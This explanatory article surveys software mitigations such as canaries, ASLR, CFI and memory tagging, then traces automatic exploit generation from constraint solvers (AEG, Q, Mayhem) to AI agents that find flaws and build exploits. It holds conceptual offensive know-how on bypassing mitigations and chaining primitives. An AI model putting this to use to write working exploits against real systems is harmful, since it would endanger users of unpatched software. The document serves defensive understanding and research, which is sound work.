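# Software Hardening Against Attackers Who Use Constraint Solvers and AI Models

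## What software hardening does and what it assumes about attackers

Software hardening makes flaws in programs hard to exploit without removing the flaws. A flaw is a programming mistake, and an exploit is an input or program that turns the mistake into a breach, for example by making a computer run an intruder's code. Each hardening measure is called a mitigation, and modern systems have many. *SoK* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 in the Linux kernel alone. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and every other program.

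Hardening exists because nobody has managed to remove the flaws from software. Much software is written in C and C++, which require programmers to manage memory by hand. *Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014) estimates that there are billions of lines of this code, too many to rewrite in safer languages, and notes that memory errors are hard to find and laborious to fix. Mitigations therefore protect programs that still contain these errors. When a mitigation detects an attack, it generally stops the program, whereas a proper repair would let the program handle the error and continue.

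Mitigations matter most while a flaw remains unpatched on a machine. The flaw may be a zero-day, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched, or an N-day, which the maker has published and patched but which remains on machines that have not been updated. When Microsoft explained its mitigations in July 2011, it addressed both cases and said the purpose was to make exploitation "difficult and costly".

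For a long time, hardening software meant making attacks difficult and costly for a small number of specialists. Constraint solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, later took over part of the specialists' work. So have AI agents, language models that repeatedly use tools, read the results and try again. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that such agents could turn some real flaws into working exploits even with standard defences switched on. How much a defence still helps against attackers with these tools depends on what it originally relied on.

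### A name that is too long

Suppose a library kiosk asks visitors to type their names. The programmer sets aside sixteen bytes of memory (a buffer) for the name but forgets to make the program check its length. A one-byte flag next to the buffer records whether the visitor is a member of staff. The return address is a little further along. It is the place in the code where the processor resumes after the function that reads the name finishes. All of this is on the stack, the region of memory where running functions keep their working data.

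The name "Ann" fits in the space reserved for it. A sixty-letter name does not, but the program copies every letter anyway, overwriting the staff note, the return address and whatever lies beyond. If the letters are random, the processor returns to a meaningless address and the kiosk crashes. An attacker who controls the bytes that land on the return address can decide which code runs next, which security researchers call control-flow hijacking. An attacker who changes only the staff note gains a librarian's access without changing the order in which the program's code runs, which is a data-only attack. Cowan (1997), in a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, quoted the researcher Steve Bellovin's recollection that an early version of Unix similarly kept its "logged in" flag right beside an input buffer.

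Reading too far also does damage. If the kiosk greets visitors by printing back more bytes than they typed, it discloses whatever was stored next to the name, which is called an information leak. In another large family of flaws, a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it through an old pointer (a stored memory address), when something else may already occupy that memory. According to a figure cited by Hu and colleagues, 70 per cent of the Linux kernel's catalogued vulnerabilities come from some form of memory corruption.

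### The mitigations

A **stack canary** is a secret value placed between a function's variables and its return address. The program checks it just before the function returns and stops if it has changed, so an overlong input such as a sixty-letter name cannot overwrite the return address undetected. *StackGuard* (Cowan, 1997) described the compiler extension that began this line of defence, and the main compilers, which translate source code into machine code, adopted stack canaries during the 2000s.

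**Non-executable memory**, or W^X, allows a block of memory to be writable or executable but never both, so bytes entered as a visitor's name can no longer run as instructions. Operating systems began adopting the rule in about 2003, and Windows added it in a 2004 update to Windows XP under the name Data Execution Prevention.

**Address randomisation** (ASLR) places code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who controls the return address does not know what to write there. The PaX project published the first design for Linux in 2001, and the main desktop systems had some form of it by about 2007. KASLR does the same for the kernel, picking a new location each time the machine starts. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) reports that Linux distributions enabled both ASLR and non-executable data by default.

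**Control-flow integrity** (CFI) restricts a running program to a set of calls, jumps and returns that its makers defined in advance. For example, the kiosk's name-reading function may return to the menu but not into the middle of the function that opens staff records. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed the technique and measured an average slowdown of 16 per cent on standard benchmarks. Coarser versions, such as Windows's Control Flow Guard, reached mainstream products from the mid-2010s. Control Flow Guard checks indirect calls, which are calls whose destination the program looks up while it runs.

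A **shadow stack** keeps a second, protected copy of every return address and compares the two copies when the function returns. Abadi and colleagues built one on top of CFI in 2005, but shadow stacks came into general use only after processors began to support them directly, around 2020.

A **sandbox** limits what a program can reach after an attacker has taken it over, but does not fix the program's flaws. A sandboxed kiosk could show the catalogue but have no way to open the staff files. Web browsers made sandboxes common from about 2008. Since 2024, Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, has also had an internal sandbox by default, which keeps a corrupted object inside the engine from directly giving an attacker access to any memory address.

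**Memory tagging** is the most recent of these defences. The hardware gives each piece of memory and each pointer a small tag and stops the program when the two do not match. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, which catches an overlong name that spills into the next piece. Memory gets a new tag when it is reused, which catches a stale pointer to its old contents. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Arm published the specification in 2019 as an aid to finding bugs, a stronger version followed in 2022, and Apple built always-on tagging into the iPhone 17 in 2025.

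Performance overhead did much to determine which defences were adopted first. In 2014 Szekeres and colleagues found that only canaries, W^X and ASLR were in wide use. All three slowed programs little and worked with existing software, but there were known ways to bypass them. Of the techniques they compared, the only one they listed without a weakness checked every memory access in a C program, and it slowed programs by 100 to 300 per cent. (Memory-safe languages such as Rust build most such checks into the language.) For years, the industry therefore relied on defences it knew to be partial, expecting that bypassing them would still take attackers a lot of work.

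### Why an exploit is a chain

An unprotected kiosk falls to a single overlong name. Put the mitigations back and the same flaw gives the attacker much less.

To get past the canary, the attacker must either learn its value, which usually takes a second flaw that leaks memory, or find a flaw that writes to a chosen spot without crossing it. W^X prevents the attacker from supplying new code, so they must use fragments of code already in the program, a technique known as code reuse. Address randomisation hides the locations of those fragments until another leak reveals them. CFI and a shadow stack block many of the remaining ways to divert the program, and push the attacker towards routes the map permits or towards data such as the staff note. Even an attacker who fully controls the kiosk program is still inside a sandbox, and escaping it takes a further exploit, often against the kernel, which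 has its own mitigations.

Specialists use the term "primitives" for the intermediate abilities an attacker gains, such as reading or writing a chosen memory address. Hu and colleagues divide kernel exploits into three phases: from the programming error to corrupted memory, from corrupted memory to a primitive, and from the primitive to the attacker's goal. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was particularly worried by the ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview to turn flaws into primitives and then combine the primitives into complete attacks.

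Exploit chains are expensive and brittle. Apple estimates that the chains spyware companies use against iPhones cost millions of dollars. If each step in a five-step chain works 80% of the time, the whole chain works about a third of the time. Vendors use the same reasoning to set priorities. In its published criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch, Microsoft reasons that a mitigation bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in something the mitigation protects or another way in.

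### Four assumptions about the attacker

**Effort.** Designers have assumed that writing exploits takes skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. That scarcity broke down early for buffer overflows. Cowan's later slide history of StackGuard recounts that specialists knew about these flaws long before 1996, but few attackers used them. In November of that year, the magazine *Phrack* printed what Cowan calls a "cook book" for such attacks, and they became rampant. The flaws already existed, but the article made it easier to learn how to exploit them. Unlike the other three assumptions, this one can fail without anyone finding a flaw in a defence.

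Canaries, address randomisation and memory tagging work only while the attacker doesn't know a secret, such as the canary's value, an address or a tag. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* calls these defences "statistical" and separates them from deterministic ones like read-only memory, which an attacker cannot make writable just by learning a secret. USENIX's *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (2017) rates statistical defences as generally weaker, because a leak can defeat them, but still valuable in practice. Abadi and colleagues warned in 2005 that secret values "may not remain secret". Hiding addresses also makes any leaked address more useful to an attacker, so kernel developers have closed leaks as well as adding secrets. Since version 4.15, Linux has by default scrambled the memory addresses that appear in its own messages.

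A defence has to cover every path an attacker might take. When Bellovin brought up the old Unix login flag in 1997, Cowan agreed that StackGuard protected only the return address, but said it still stopped most of the attacks he had been able to collect. *CleanStack* (2025) similarly criticises current stack defences for concentrating on return addresses and missing changes to a function's other variables. Some software is also hard to protect fully. Browsers compile JavaScript into machine code while they run, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that memory must never be both writable and executable, and some programs leave part of their memory at a fixed address despite ASLR.

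The fullest count comes from Hu and colleagues, who analysed 121 public exploits for the Linux kernel and sorted their methods into 64 recurring techniques. They found no defence against 23 of the techniques and judged 31 of the 51 mitigations bypassable or obsolete. Of the 10 Linux distributions they inspected, 4 had inappropriate settings. These figures do not measure how hard each technique is to carry out or how often it fails. The sample also leaves out exploits that governments and criminals keep to themselves, although Hu and colleagues argue that public research already covers their common methods. Even so, a kernel with no defence against 23 techniques depends for much of its safety on how hard those techniques are to combine.

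Hardening that relies on a secret assumes the attacker gets few attempts. If the secret has *n* unknown bits, a blind guess succeeds once in 2ⁿ tries. Arm's memory tags have four bits, so a guess at a random tag works about one time in sixteen, and eleven independent guesses give better than even odds. An address with sixteen unknown bits has 65,536 possible values. If the layout doesn't change between tries, an attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average, which takes less than an hour at ten guesses a second. Szekeres and colleagues therefore considered randomisation on 32-bit systems weak against brute force.

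Small secrets can still protect a program because wrong guesses are usually noticeable. A failed guess usually crashes the program, and with memory tagging the system also logs the event, so somebody may notice and repair the flaw before an attacker guesses correctly. This works well for a phone whose owner sees an app crash, or for a kernel whose crash takes the whole machine down. It works poorly for a server that restarts a failed process thousands of times a day without alerting anyone, and it fails completely when a guess leaves no trace. For example, modern processors run instructions ahead of time based on a prediction and discard the work if the prediction was wrong. Apple notes that attacks exploiting this can disclose secrets without causing a crash.

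### Raising the cost, and being sound

A defence makes attacks harder if it makes success slower, rarer or more expensive. A sound defence holds against any attacker within a stated model, however clever, patient or well equipped. Soundness therefore always depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do and what the defence is meant to prevent.

Abadi and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly. They assume an attacker with full control over the program's data memory, and they claim that even this attacker can never make the program execute an instruction outside its map of permitted control flow. This guarantee requires that the program cannot rewrite its own code, that it cannot run data as code, and that the labels marking valid destinations appear nowhere else in the code. The first two conditions amount to W^X, so this defense relies on another mitigation. They proved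 the design correct under these conditions, but only for an abstract machine with a simpler instruction set than a commercial processor's.

They also described a version that would work without non-executable data, by choosing the labels at random and hoping that the attacker could not guess them. They rejected it because a lucky, persistent or knowledgeable attacker would still succeed. The two versions have nearly the same code, but only the random-label version's security depends on the attacker's skill.

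A sound defence may still guarantee little. CFI does not stop attacks that follow only permitted control-flow paths. Abadi and colleagues examined well-known exploits by hand and found that CFI would have stopped all of them except Nimda and a few like it, which tricked programs into launching dangerous software through permitted paths. *Shining Light On Shadow Stacks* (2018) assumes an attacker who can read and write any memory, but excludes data-only attacks and attacks that corrupt calls rather than returns. Such a defence would protect the kiosk's return address but leave the staff note exposed. Abadi and colleagues write that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities". An attacker with unlimited skill gains nothing by attacking the guarantee itself, so they look for an attack it doesn't cover or a condition that doesn't hold in practice.

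Vendors draw a similar line. Microsoft's patching criteria separate security boundaries, such as the one around the kernel or an application sandbox, from "defense-in-depth" features, which may have limitations by design. Microsoft promises to fix sufficiently serious holes in the boundaries. It classes non-executable memory, both forms of address randomisation and Control Flow Guard as defense-in-depth, and by default it does not issue security updates for bypasses of them. The literature includes a proof for control-flow integrity, but Control Flow Guard, the coarser version in Windows, comes with no promise of repair. The boundaries are not proven either. A sandbox's rule may allow no exceptions, but ordinary code enforces it, and Microsoft's promise to fix holes in that code implies that it expects some.

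## How constraint solvers came to be used in exploit writing

Much of the work of writing an exploit is arithmetic. Someone who finds that an overlong input overwrites a return address must still work out how many bytes to send, how the program will change them on the way and which checks they have to pass. For decades people did this by hand. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) still described the state of the art as "for a human to think very hard". By then, researchers had begun to show that constraint solvers could do part of this work, at least for simple flaws on weakly defended machines.

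### What a solver does

The simplest kind of constraint solver, a SAT solver, handles only variables that are true or false. No known method solves every SAT problem quickly, but good heuristics make many practical ones easy. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver also handles fixed-size whole numbers, arithmetic and comparisons, which are close to what a processor works with. It either returns values that satisfy the conditions or proves that none exist, unless it runs out of time or memory.

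Suppose a program receives messages in which one byte, *n*, gives the length of the text that follows. The program adds 16 for a header and accepts the message if the total is at most 64, the size of the space it has set aside. The programmer expects this to allow texts of up to 48 bytes. But the program keeps the total in a single byte, which can only hold the numbers 0 to 255, so a sum that goes past 255 starts again from 0. To find out whether this matters, one can ask the solver for an *n* that is too large but still passes:

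*n* > 48 and (*n* + 16) mod 256 ≤ 64

The solver returns 240 because 240 + 16 is 256, which wraps around to 0, so the program would accept a text five times longer than it has room for.

Trying all 256 values would also have worked here, but two 32-bit inputs have about 18 quintillion combinations. A solver avoids trying most of them by ruling out whole groups of values. Any *n* here equals 16*h* + *l*, where *h* and *l* each lie between 0 and 15. Adding 16 raises *h* by one and leaves *l* unchanged. If *h* is below 3, *n* is too small to count. If *h* is 3, the total is 64 + *l*, which passes only when *l* is 0, and then *n* is 48, which is not too large. If *h* is between 4 and 14, the total is at least 80 and fails the check. If *h* is 15, the sum wraps around to *l*, which always passes, so the only answers are the sixteen values from 240 to 255.

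If a programmer changes the check to *n* ≤ 48, the solver has to find a number that is both above 48 and at most 48, and it proves that none exists. A defender can therefore verify the repair with the same query an attacker uses to find the flaw. The proof covers every possible *n*, unlike tests on a few sample messages, but it covers only this check. The program is still vulnerable if another part of it copies the text without checking its length.

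### From a program to a formula

A constraint solver needs the conditions on a program's input written down, and a real program may have thousands of them. Symbolic execution writes them down automatically. It runs the program with a symbol in place of the input and records what the code does to that symbol. At each branch, it also records the condition for going each way. The conditions along one path make up its path condition, and any input that satisfies them will make the program follow that path.

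*SMT Solvers for Software Security* (Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles, 2012) gives a small example in which a program doubles an input byte, subtracts 15 and then branches on whether the result is zero. When asked for an input that makes the result 11, the solver returns 13. It would report that no input makes the result zero, because doubling gives an even number and 15 is odd. Nobody therefore needs to examine the code that runs only in that case.

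An exploit needs more than a reachable path. Avgerinos and colleagues wrote the requirement as a conjunction, where *x* is the input:

bug(*x*) and exploit(*x*)

The bug condition holds if the input *x* causes a memory error. The exploit condition holds if the error leaves the program in the state the attacker wants, typically with the attacker's code about to run. Ordinary verification tries to show that no input makes a program unsafe. Exploit generation uses the same method to find an input that meets both conditions, and that input is the exploit.

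The main difficulty is the number of paths. Every branch can double it, so thirty branches in a row can give more than a billion paths, and a loop can give an unlimited number. Solving a single formula is usually quick. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a later overview by the Carnegie Mellon University group that built AEG, describes an experiment with 5.6 million queries in which the solver took a second or less on 99.98 per cent of the queries it finished.

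### Exploits from patches

A patch shows where a flaw was. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) used this to automate part of attacking N-days. Many patches add a missing check on the input, like the *n* ≤ 48 above. Their system compared the old and new versions of a program, identified the added checks and used a solver to find an input that would fail one of them. The patched program would reject such an input, but it might trigger the flaw in the old program.

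They tried this on five Microsoft programs and produced an input that worked against each. No single way of building the formula succeeded on all five. Following one recorded run of the program worked for three of them, reasoning about all the relevant paths at once worked for two, and a mixture worked for four. For one of the flaws, the solver took about 20 seconds on a formula covering 496 paths but ran out of memory on one covering 10,416. The quickest success took under 30 seconds from start to finish and the slowest a little over six minutes, nearly all of it spent comparing the two versions.

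Brumley and colleagues suggested that vendors distribute patches in encrypted form and then release the key to everyone at once. An earlier study had found that it took about 24 hours for 80 per cent of the machines using Windows Update to contact it, so anyone who received a patch early could attack machines that had not yet had a chance to download it. Brumley and colleagues recognised that customers might dislike holding a patch they could not install.

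Practitioners were unimpressed. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the paper's "exploit" did not work as one, and that the system automated only one step of many. The objection is partly fair. Brumley and colleagues counted as an exploit any input that broke a stated safety rule. Of their five, one froze the machine and another disclosed protected files, which are both real attacks. The other three at first only crashed the program. The solver did the arithmetic, but the memory layout changed each time the program started, so to take control the researchers had to launch the attack repeatedly until the layout happened to match.

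### Finding the flaw as well

AEG, a 2011 system from Carnegie Mellon, searched for the flaw itself. It explored paths through a program's source code symbolically until it found a memory error, then ran the compiled program to see how its memory was laid out. It needed the second step because source code doesn't show the actual layout. Copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer is an error in C, for example, but compilers commonly round the buffer up to 16 bytes, which makes the error harmless. AEG combined the information from the source code and the run into one formula, passed it to a solver and tested the resulting exploit by running it.

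To limit the number of paths, the system explored only inputs that could plausibly cause trouble, such as those long enough to overflow a buffer. It also prioritized paths on which it had already found a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who makes one mistake is likely to make others. KLEE, the symbolic execution tool the group built AEG on, found only one of the flaws by itself.

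AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking 114.6 seconds on average and about 21 minutes at most. Two of the exploited flaws were zero-days. Ten exploits needed no hints from the user. For five, the user had to specify how the input began, and for the last, the user supplied almost the entire input. The researchers chose the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results do not show how often AEG would succeed on software picked at random. They also said they were not trying to get past address randomisation and W^X.

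Avgerinos and colleagues argued that AEG undermined the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to find new flaws and write exploits for them. Heelan, who had built a similar system for a master's thesis at Oxford in 2009, criticized this claim in a blog post. Heelan wrote that the flaws AEG handled were so simple that people who had never seen a debugger learned to write comparable exploits within a couple of days in an introductory course, and that AEG did not work at all on harder flaws. Avgerinos and colleagues had also called heap overflows a "straight-forward extension". Heelan replied that exploiting the heap, the region from which a program requests memory as it runs, first required finding ways to control where data is placed there, which AEG could not do.

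Heelan's argument is the stronger one for the software most people worry about, such as browsers. But judging by the course, AEG did replace a couple of days of training, and perhaps some hours of work for each flaw, on programs that had no effective mitigations.

### Q and the gaps in the defences

By 2011 the main desktop systems advertised both W^X and address randomisation, which together would usually have stopped AEG's exploits. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2011), in *Q*, examined whether these defences were effective as vendors had deployed them.

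Address randomisation and W^X had many gaps. Linux randomised the stack, the heap and shared libraries, but left a program's own code at a fixed address unless its developers chose to randomise it too. On Windows Vista and Windows 7, a program and every library it used had to opt in to randomisation. Java, Adobe Reader, Firefox and QuickTime had not opted in, or loaded a library that had not. Mac OS X 10.6 did not randomise the stack, the heap or the program's code. W^X often depended on hardware support, and Windows applied it only to programs marked as compatible. Vendors accepted these gaps because complete randomisation slowed some programs and broke others.

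Code reuse needs code at a known address, and earlier researchers had automated it only for bodies of code of about a megabyte or more. The code left unrandomised in 2011 was usually far smaller, and nobody knew whether it was enough. Q searched this code for usable fragments and used a solver to confirm what each one did from every possible starting state. It then assembled fragments into a payload, the part of an exploit that runs once the attacker has control. Small programs lack many useful kinds of fragment, so Q looked for combinations of other fragments that had the same effect.

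The researchers ran Q on the 1,298 programs in one directory of a researcher's Ubuntu machine, leaving out 66 that were fully randomised. Q could build a payload for 80 per cent of the programs larger than 20 kilobytes. Payloads that could call any function in the system's main library needed more material, and Q reached 80 per cent for these only among programs larger than 100 kilobytes. An attacker also needs a flaw through which to deliver the payload, so the researchers gave Q public exploits that did not get past the two defences. It adapted nine of them, five on Windows and four on Linux, taking between 40 seconds and a little over six minutes for each. The researchers did not report how many others they tried, and said that Q sometimes failed.

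Q's success depended on the fixed-address code. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reliably attack fully randomised Linux programs, because they did not know where any fragment would be. They recommended that operating-system designers look again at randomising everything, and noted that control-flow integrity would also limit such attacks. Their results were therefore evidence against partial deployment but not against address randomisation itself. Partial deployment had assumed that a few kilobytes of fixed code were too little to be worth an attacker's effort.

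### Why most early systems switched the defences off

Q was unusual in targeting deployed mitigations. Vanegue and colleagues, including Heelan, reviewed the field in 2012 and found that most systems worked only with common protections disabled. They attributed this to the formulas given to the solvers. In the accompanying slides, they wrote that solvers "perform great" once somebody has defined the problem, but do not define it themselves.

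Their reasoning starts from bug-finding, where solvers had already succeeded. Whether an integer sum can overflow depends only on the operations the program performs on its input. The path condition records all of those, so the formula describes the problem almost completely. The same holds for a simple stack overflow on an undefended machine, where success depends on which bytes reach the return address and how they are changed on the way. Researchers could therefore add a few fixed exploit templates to existing symbolic execution tools and get results with little effort.

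Solving a path condition is not enough to exploit heap flaws. An attacker who overflows one block of heap memory needs to know what lies next to it, and that depends on the program's earlier requests for memory. A path condition can describe the contents of a block but not how a different input would have rearranged the blocks, so even a faster solver couldn't use it to find the input that puts a useful target in the right place.

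Secrets cause a different problem for solvers. Suppose the program in the small example also compares part of each message with a random 16-bit number that it never reveals. The formula now contains an unknown that the attacker does not choose. The solver can immediately find a matching message for any one value of that number, but no single message matches all 65,536 values. Canaries and full address randomisation cause the same problem. Vanegue and colleagues observed that research on automatic exploits had so far ignored leaks.

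They thought researchers could either simplify the target until the formula described it accurately, as switching off the defences did, or build richer models of memory and its defences. They also doubted that fixed recipes would remain useful, because exploits increasingly relied on details of a particular program and a particular flaw. They expected more from tools that let a skilled person supply some of the conditions.

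Verification ran into the same trouble. Vanegue and colleagues used a simplified version of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail, which came to light in 2003. A loop reads an address and moves a limit up and down as brackets close and open, and in the flawed version one missing line lets the limit creep past the end of the buffer. The solver could tell the flawed loop from the repaired one, but only after a person had stated exactly how the limit should behave:

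| Open brackets | Limit in the repaired loop |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| One kind | 14 |
| Both kinds | 13 |

The solver checks that the statement holds at the start, and that if it holds before one pass through the loop, it also holds after it. Together, these checks prove that it holds for any number of passes. A looser statement, of the sort a tool might guess automatically, allowed a limit of 14 with both kinds open. The repaired loop never reaches that state, but the next step from it leads to a state the looser statement forbids, so the proof failed even though the program was correct. Vanegue and colleagues knew of no public tool that could have found the right statement without help.

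### Copy protection

Vanegue and colleagues examined three applications of solvers: exploit writing, finding flaws and analysing copy protection. Software makers and malware writers often disguise code to make it hard to read. Some protection tools translate parts of a program into a randomly generated private language, which an equally disguised interpreter runs. An analyst can write a tool to undo the translation, and can use a solver to check the result for short stretches of code without branches. The analyst asks the solver for an input on which the original and the recovered version behave differently. If the solver proves that none exists, the two are equivalent. In one commercial protection product, this method found instructions that the product itself had probably translated wrongly.

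Analysts have also used solvers to defeat home-made licence checks. The analyst writes the check as a formula with the licence key as the unknown, and the solver searches for a key that passes. Vanegue and colleagues describe a check that was easy to defeat this way because the program took the same path whatever key the user typed. Checks with many branches that depend on the input are harder to write as a formula.

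A home-made scheme of this kind protects a product mainly because working backwards through it by hand is tedious, and a solver can automate that work. Strong cryptography holds up better against solvers. The Carnegie Mellon overview lists hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, among the things that often stop them. Even a licence check with sound cryptography can fail, though, because the program runs on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can remove the check.

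### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The Carnegie Mellon group then built Mayhem, which needed only the compiled program. In June 2012 they ran crude tests on 1,168 programs from the Debian version of Linux and found 52 distinct bugs. They checked the bugs by hand and judged five exploitable. Mayhem wrote exploits for four of these, taking between half a second and 28 seconds. It failed on the fifth because of one unnecessary condition in the formula, and finished in under five seconds once the researchers deleted that condition. They did not consider here whether the operating system's defences would have stopped the attacks.

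*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a larger run over 37,391 Debian programs. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that gave control of a command line, at $21 per exploit. That is far less than Apple's estimate for an iPhone spyware chain, but the targets were mostly obscure utilities. Brumley co-founded the company that develops Mayhem.

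The overview responded directly to the sceptics of 2012. It conceded that complicated flaws and large programs, such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, were out of reach. But it was optimistic, noting that eight years earlier such techniques could analyse only a single library call.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested the field in a public competition. According to the agency's own account, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their machines competed there for more than eight hours on an isolated network, without human help. Each machine had to find flaws in software that DARPA had commissioned for the event and nobody had analysed before, exploit them in its opponents' copies and patch its own.

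A patch lost points if it broke the program or slowed it down, problems that also affect whether people install a defence in practice. Mayhem automatically added specific repairs to programs, along with control-flow integrity, canaries and other mitigations, and then measured the effect. If a patch reduced performance by more than 5 per cent, it was sometimes better to keep running the flawed original. Over the 95 rounds, machines also received their opponents' patches and could study or copy them.

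Mayhem won, and DARPA (2016) awarded its makers $2 million. Symbolic execution contributed less to the win than its prominence in the research literature might suggest. Brumley reports that Mayhem found 67 per cent of its bugs by fuzzing and 33 per cent by symbolic execution. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The two methods' contributions overlap, because symbolic execution often got the program past a difficult check and the fuzzer then found the bug behind it.

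The organisers of the DEF CON hacking conference then invited Mayhem to play against the best human teams. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said beforehand that anything better than last place would be "shocking". Mayhem came last of 15, with 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555. It was less than 2 per cent behind the team above it, however, and had beaten some teams on two of the three days. The winning team, which Brumley also advised, suspected that one line of code was vulnerable but could not exploit it. Mayhem did so in a fraction of a second, because the hard part was keeping track of a very complicated program state.

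### What solvers could not automate

Heelan returned to the subject in 2016 for a doctorate and found the same weakness in every system up to and including the Cyber Grand Challenge entrants. They looked for an input that crashed the program, then tried to rewrite it into an exploit in a single step. Professional exploit writers rarely work that way. They usually start with the crashing input but often discard most of it, and the flaw becomes one part of a longer program that may first arrange memory, then leak an address, and only later take control. According to Heelan's survey, almost every system still dealt with stack overflows, and none handled information leaks, address randomisation, browsers or kernels.

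Heelan responded by splitting exploit writing into stages and giving each its own method, with solvers in a minor role. *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (2018) addressed how to place two blocks of heap memory next to each other, a problem that path conditions could not express. Its search tool ran sequences of ordinary operations in the target program, checked where the blocks ended up, and tried again, without modeling the heap. A person wrote the rest of the exploit and marked where the tool should fill in the heap arrangement.

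A later system, Gollum, reversed the order of the work. It assumed that the heap was already in the desired arrangement and tried to build the rest of the exploit. It began the slow search for a way to produce that arrangement only if this succeeded. Heelan tested Gollum on ten known flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters and found that a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best attempts so far, solved far more layouts than random search. Gollum had to be given the flaw, and it did not deal with address randomisation or leaks.

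Brumley, writing as the winner of the machine contest, drew a similar boundary. Machines were precise and could repeat the same analysis on every program in existence, but people had to decide which part of a program deserved attention, and only people invented new kinds of attack. Brumley's example was the timing attack, in which the time a program takes to answer reveals something about a secret, even if the answer itself does not. Once someone had thought of such leaks and described them to a machine, it could search for them everywhere. Exploit writers also had to choose a strategy, work out how one flaw could supply what another lacked, and change the plan when a defence got in the way, until AI agents began to attempt these tasks too.

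## How AI agents write exploits

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called a harness. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or running a command, and adds each result to the text the model reads next. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents this way, and agents that write exploits work the same way.

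In the length check from the previous section, a program adds 16 to a message's length and keeps the total in one byte. An agent reads the code that receives messages and guesses that a very large length will make the total wrap around and pass the check. It sends a test message with a length of 240, and the program rejects it. The agent rereads the code and finds an earlier rule that every message must carry a checksum, a number computed from its contents. It writes a few lines of code to compute the checksum and tries again. This time a memory checker, a tool that stops a program at its first memory error, reports a write beyond the end of the buffer.

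A solver would have found the 240 faster, but somebody would first have had to suspect that particular sum. The agent only had to calculate the checksum, while a solver has to handle it as part of the formula and can fail if it is complicated.

### Payer's four stages

In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (April 2026), Mathias Payer writes that people in 2025 mostly used models for static analysis, which means examining code without running it. They asked a chatbot to find flaws in a file and write a report. Sometimes this worked very well, but most reports described flaws that nobody could reproduce, and these reports flooded the programmes through which companies pay for bug reports. Models became much more useful once they could run the code and learn from the result. Payer describes a workflow in which four agents work in turn, each starting from what the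 last one produced.

| What the agent does | What it produces | Closest older method |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code file by file and lists possible flaws | Hundreds of mostly incomplete reports | Static analysis |
| Looks for an input that reaches the suspect code | A few reachable flaws and some false alarms | Symbolic execution |
| Alters that input until the flaw shows itself | A few confirmed crashes | Fuzzing |
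| Builds on the crash and gets past the mitigations | An exploit | Manual work |

Payer calls this stage a "poor man's" version of symbolic execution, but the comparison is loose. Symbolic execution reasons about every input that follows a path and can sometimes prove that no input does. An agent tries one input at a time, and if it fails to reach the suspect code, the result doesn't show whether the code is unreachable or the agent guessed badly. This matters more to a defender, who wants to know that no working input exists, than to an attacker, who needs only one.

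Payer also argues that agents make "tedious mitigations useless", because an agent can keep improving an exploit without help until it gets past them. The post gives no measurements to support this, but it does identify the stage that older tools had automated least.

### Defining the problem

Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles observed in 2012 that solvers do well once somebody has defined the problem. In exploit writing, defining the problem means choosing a flaw, a plan of attack, and another plan when a mitigation blocks the first. A path condition contains none of these choices.

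Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about such choices. Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI tools, attributes the agents' success to built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force, in a summary of an essay by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek. The essay, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, predicted that much important research would soon consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and asking it for zero-days.

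This explanation is plausible but hard to test on an agent that does everything itself. Systems that divide the work between a model and a solver give better evidence, because researchers can remove one part and see how the results change.

*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system named SAILOR. To examine one function deep inside a large program, a symbolic execution engine needs a small driver program. The driver calls the function, marks the values that the engine should treat as unknown, replaces irrelevant code with stand-ins and defines what counts as a memory error. Writing a driver requires expert knowledge of both the engine and the target program. In one case, the target's main data structure had more than 40 fields, but the driver needed only three.

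SAILOR used GPT-5 to write the drivers. Static analysis first flagged 87,385 suspicious places in ten C and C++ projects totaling 6.8 million lines of code. For each place it examined, GPT-5 read the surrounding code, wrote a driver and had up to 60 turns to correct it using messages from the compiler and from KLEE, the engine on which the Carnegie Mellon group had built AEG. If KLEE found an input that caused a memory error, SAILOR replayed it against the unmodified project. This confirmed 379 previously unknown flaws.

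The researchers then removed parts of the system. When the model had to write each driver in one attempt, 228 of 281 drivers failed to compile and the rest confirmed no flaws, so the model's first driver was usually unusable until it had been repeatedly corrected. Without the list of suspicious places, the full loop confirmed only 31 flaws. The researchers also tried 86 drivers written by people, most adapted from existing fuzzing tests, and these confirmed none. The human-written drivers started from a project's public functions, which gave KLEE far too many paths. Experts might have succeeded if they had written a driver for each target.

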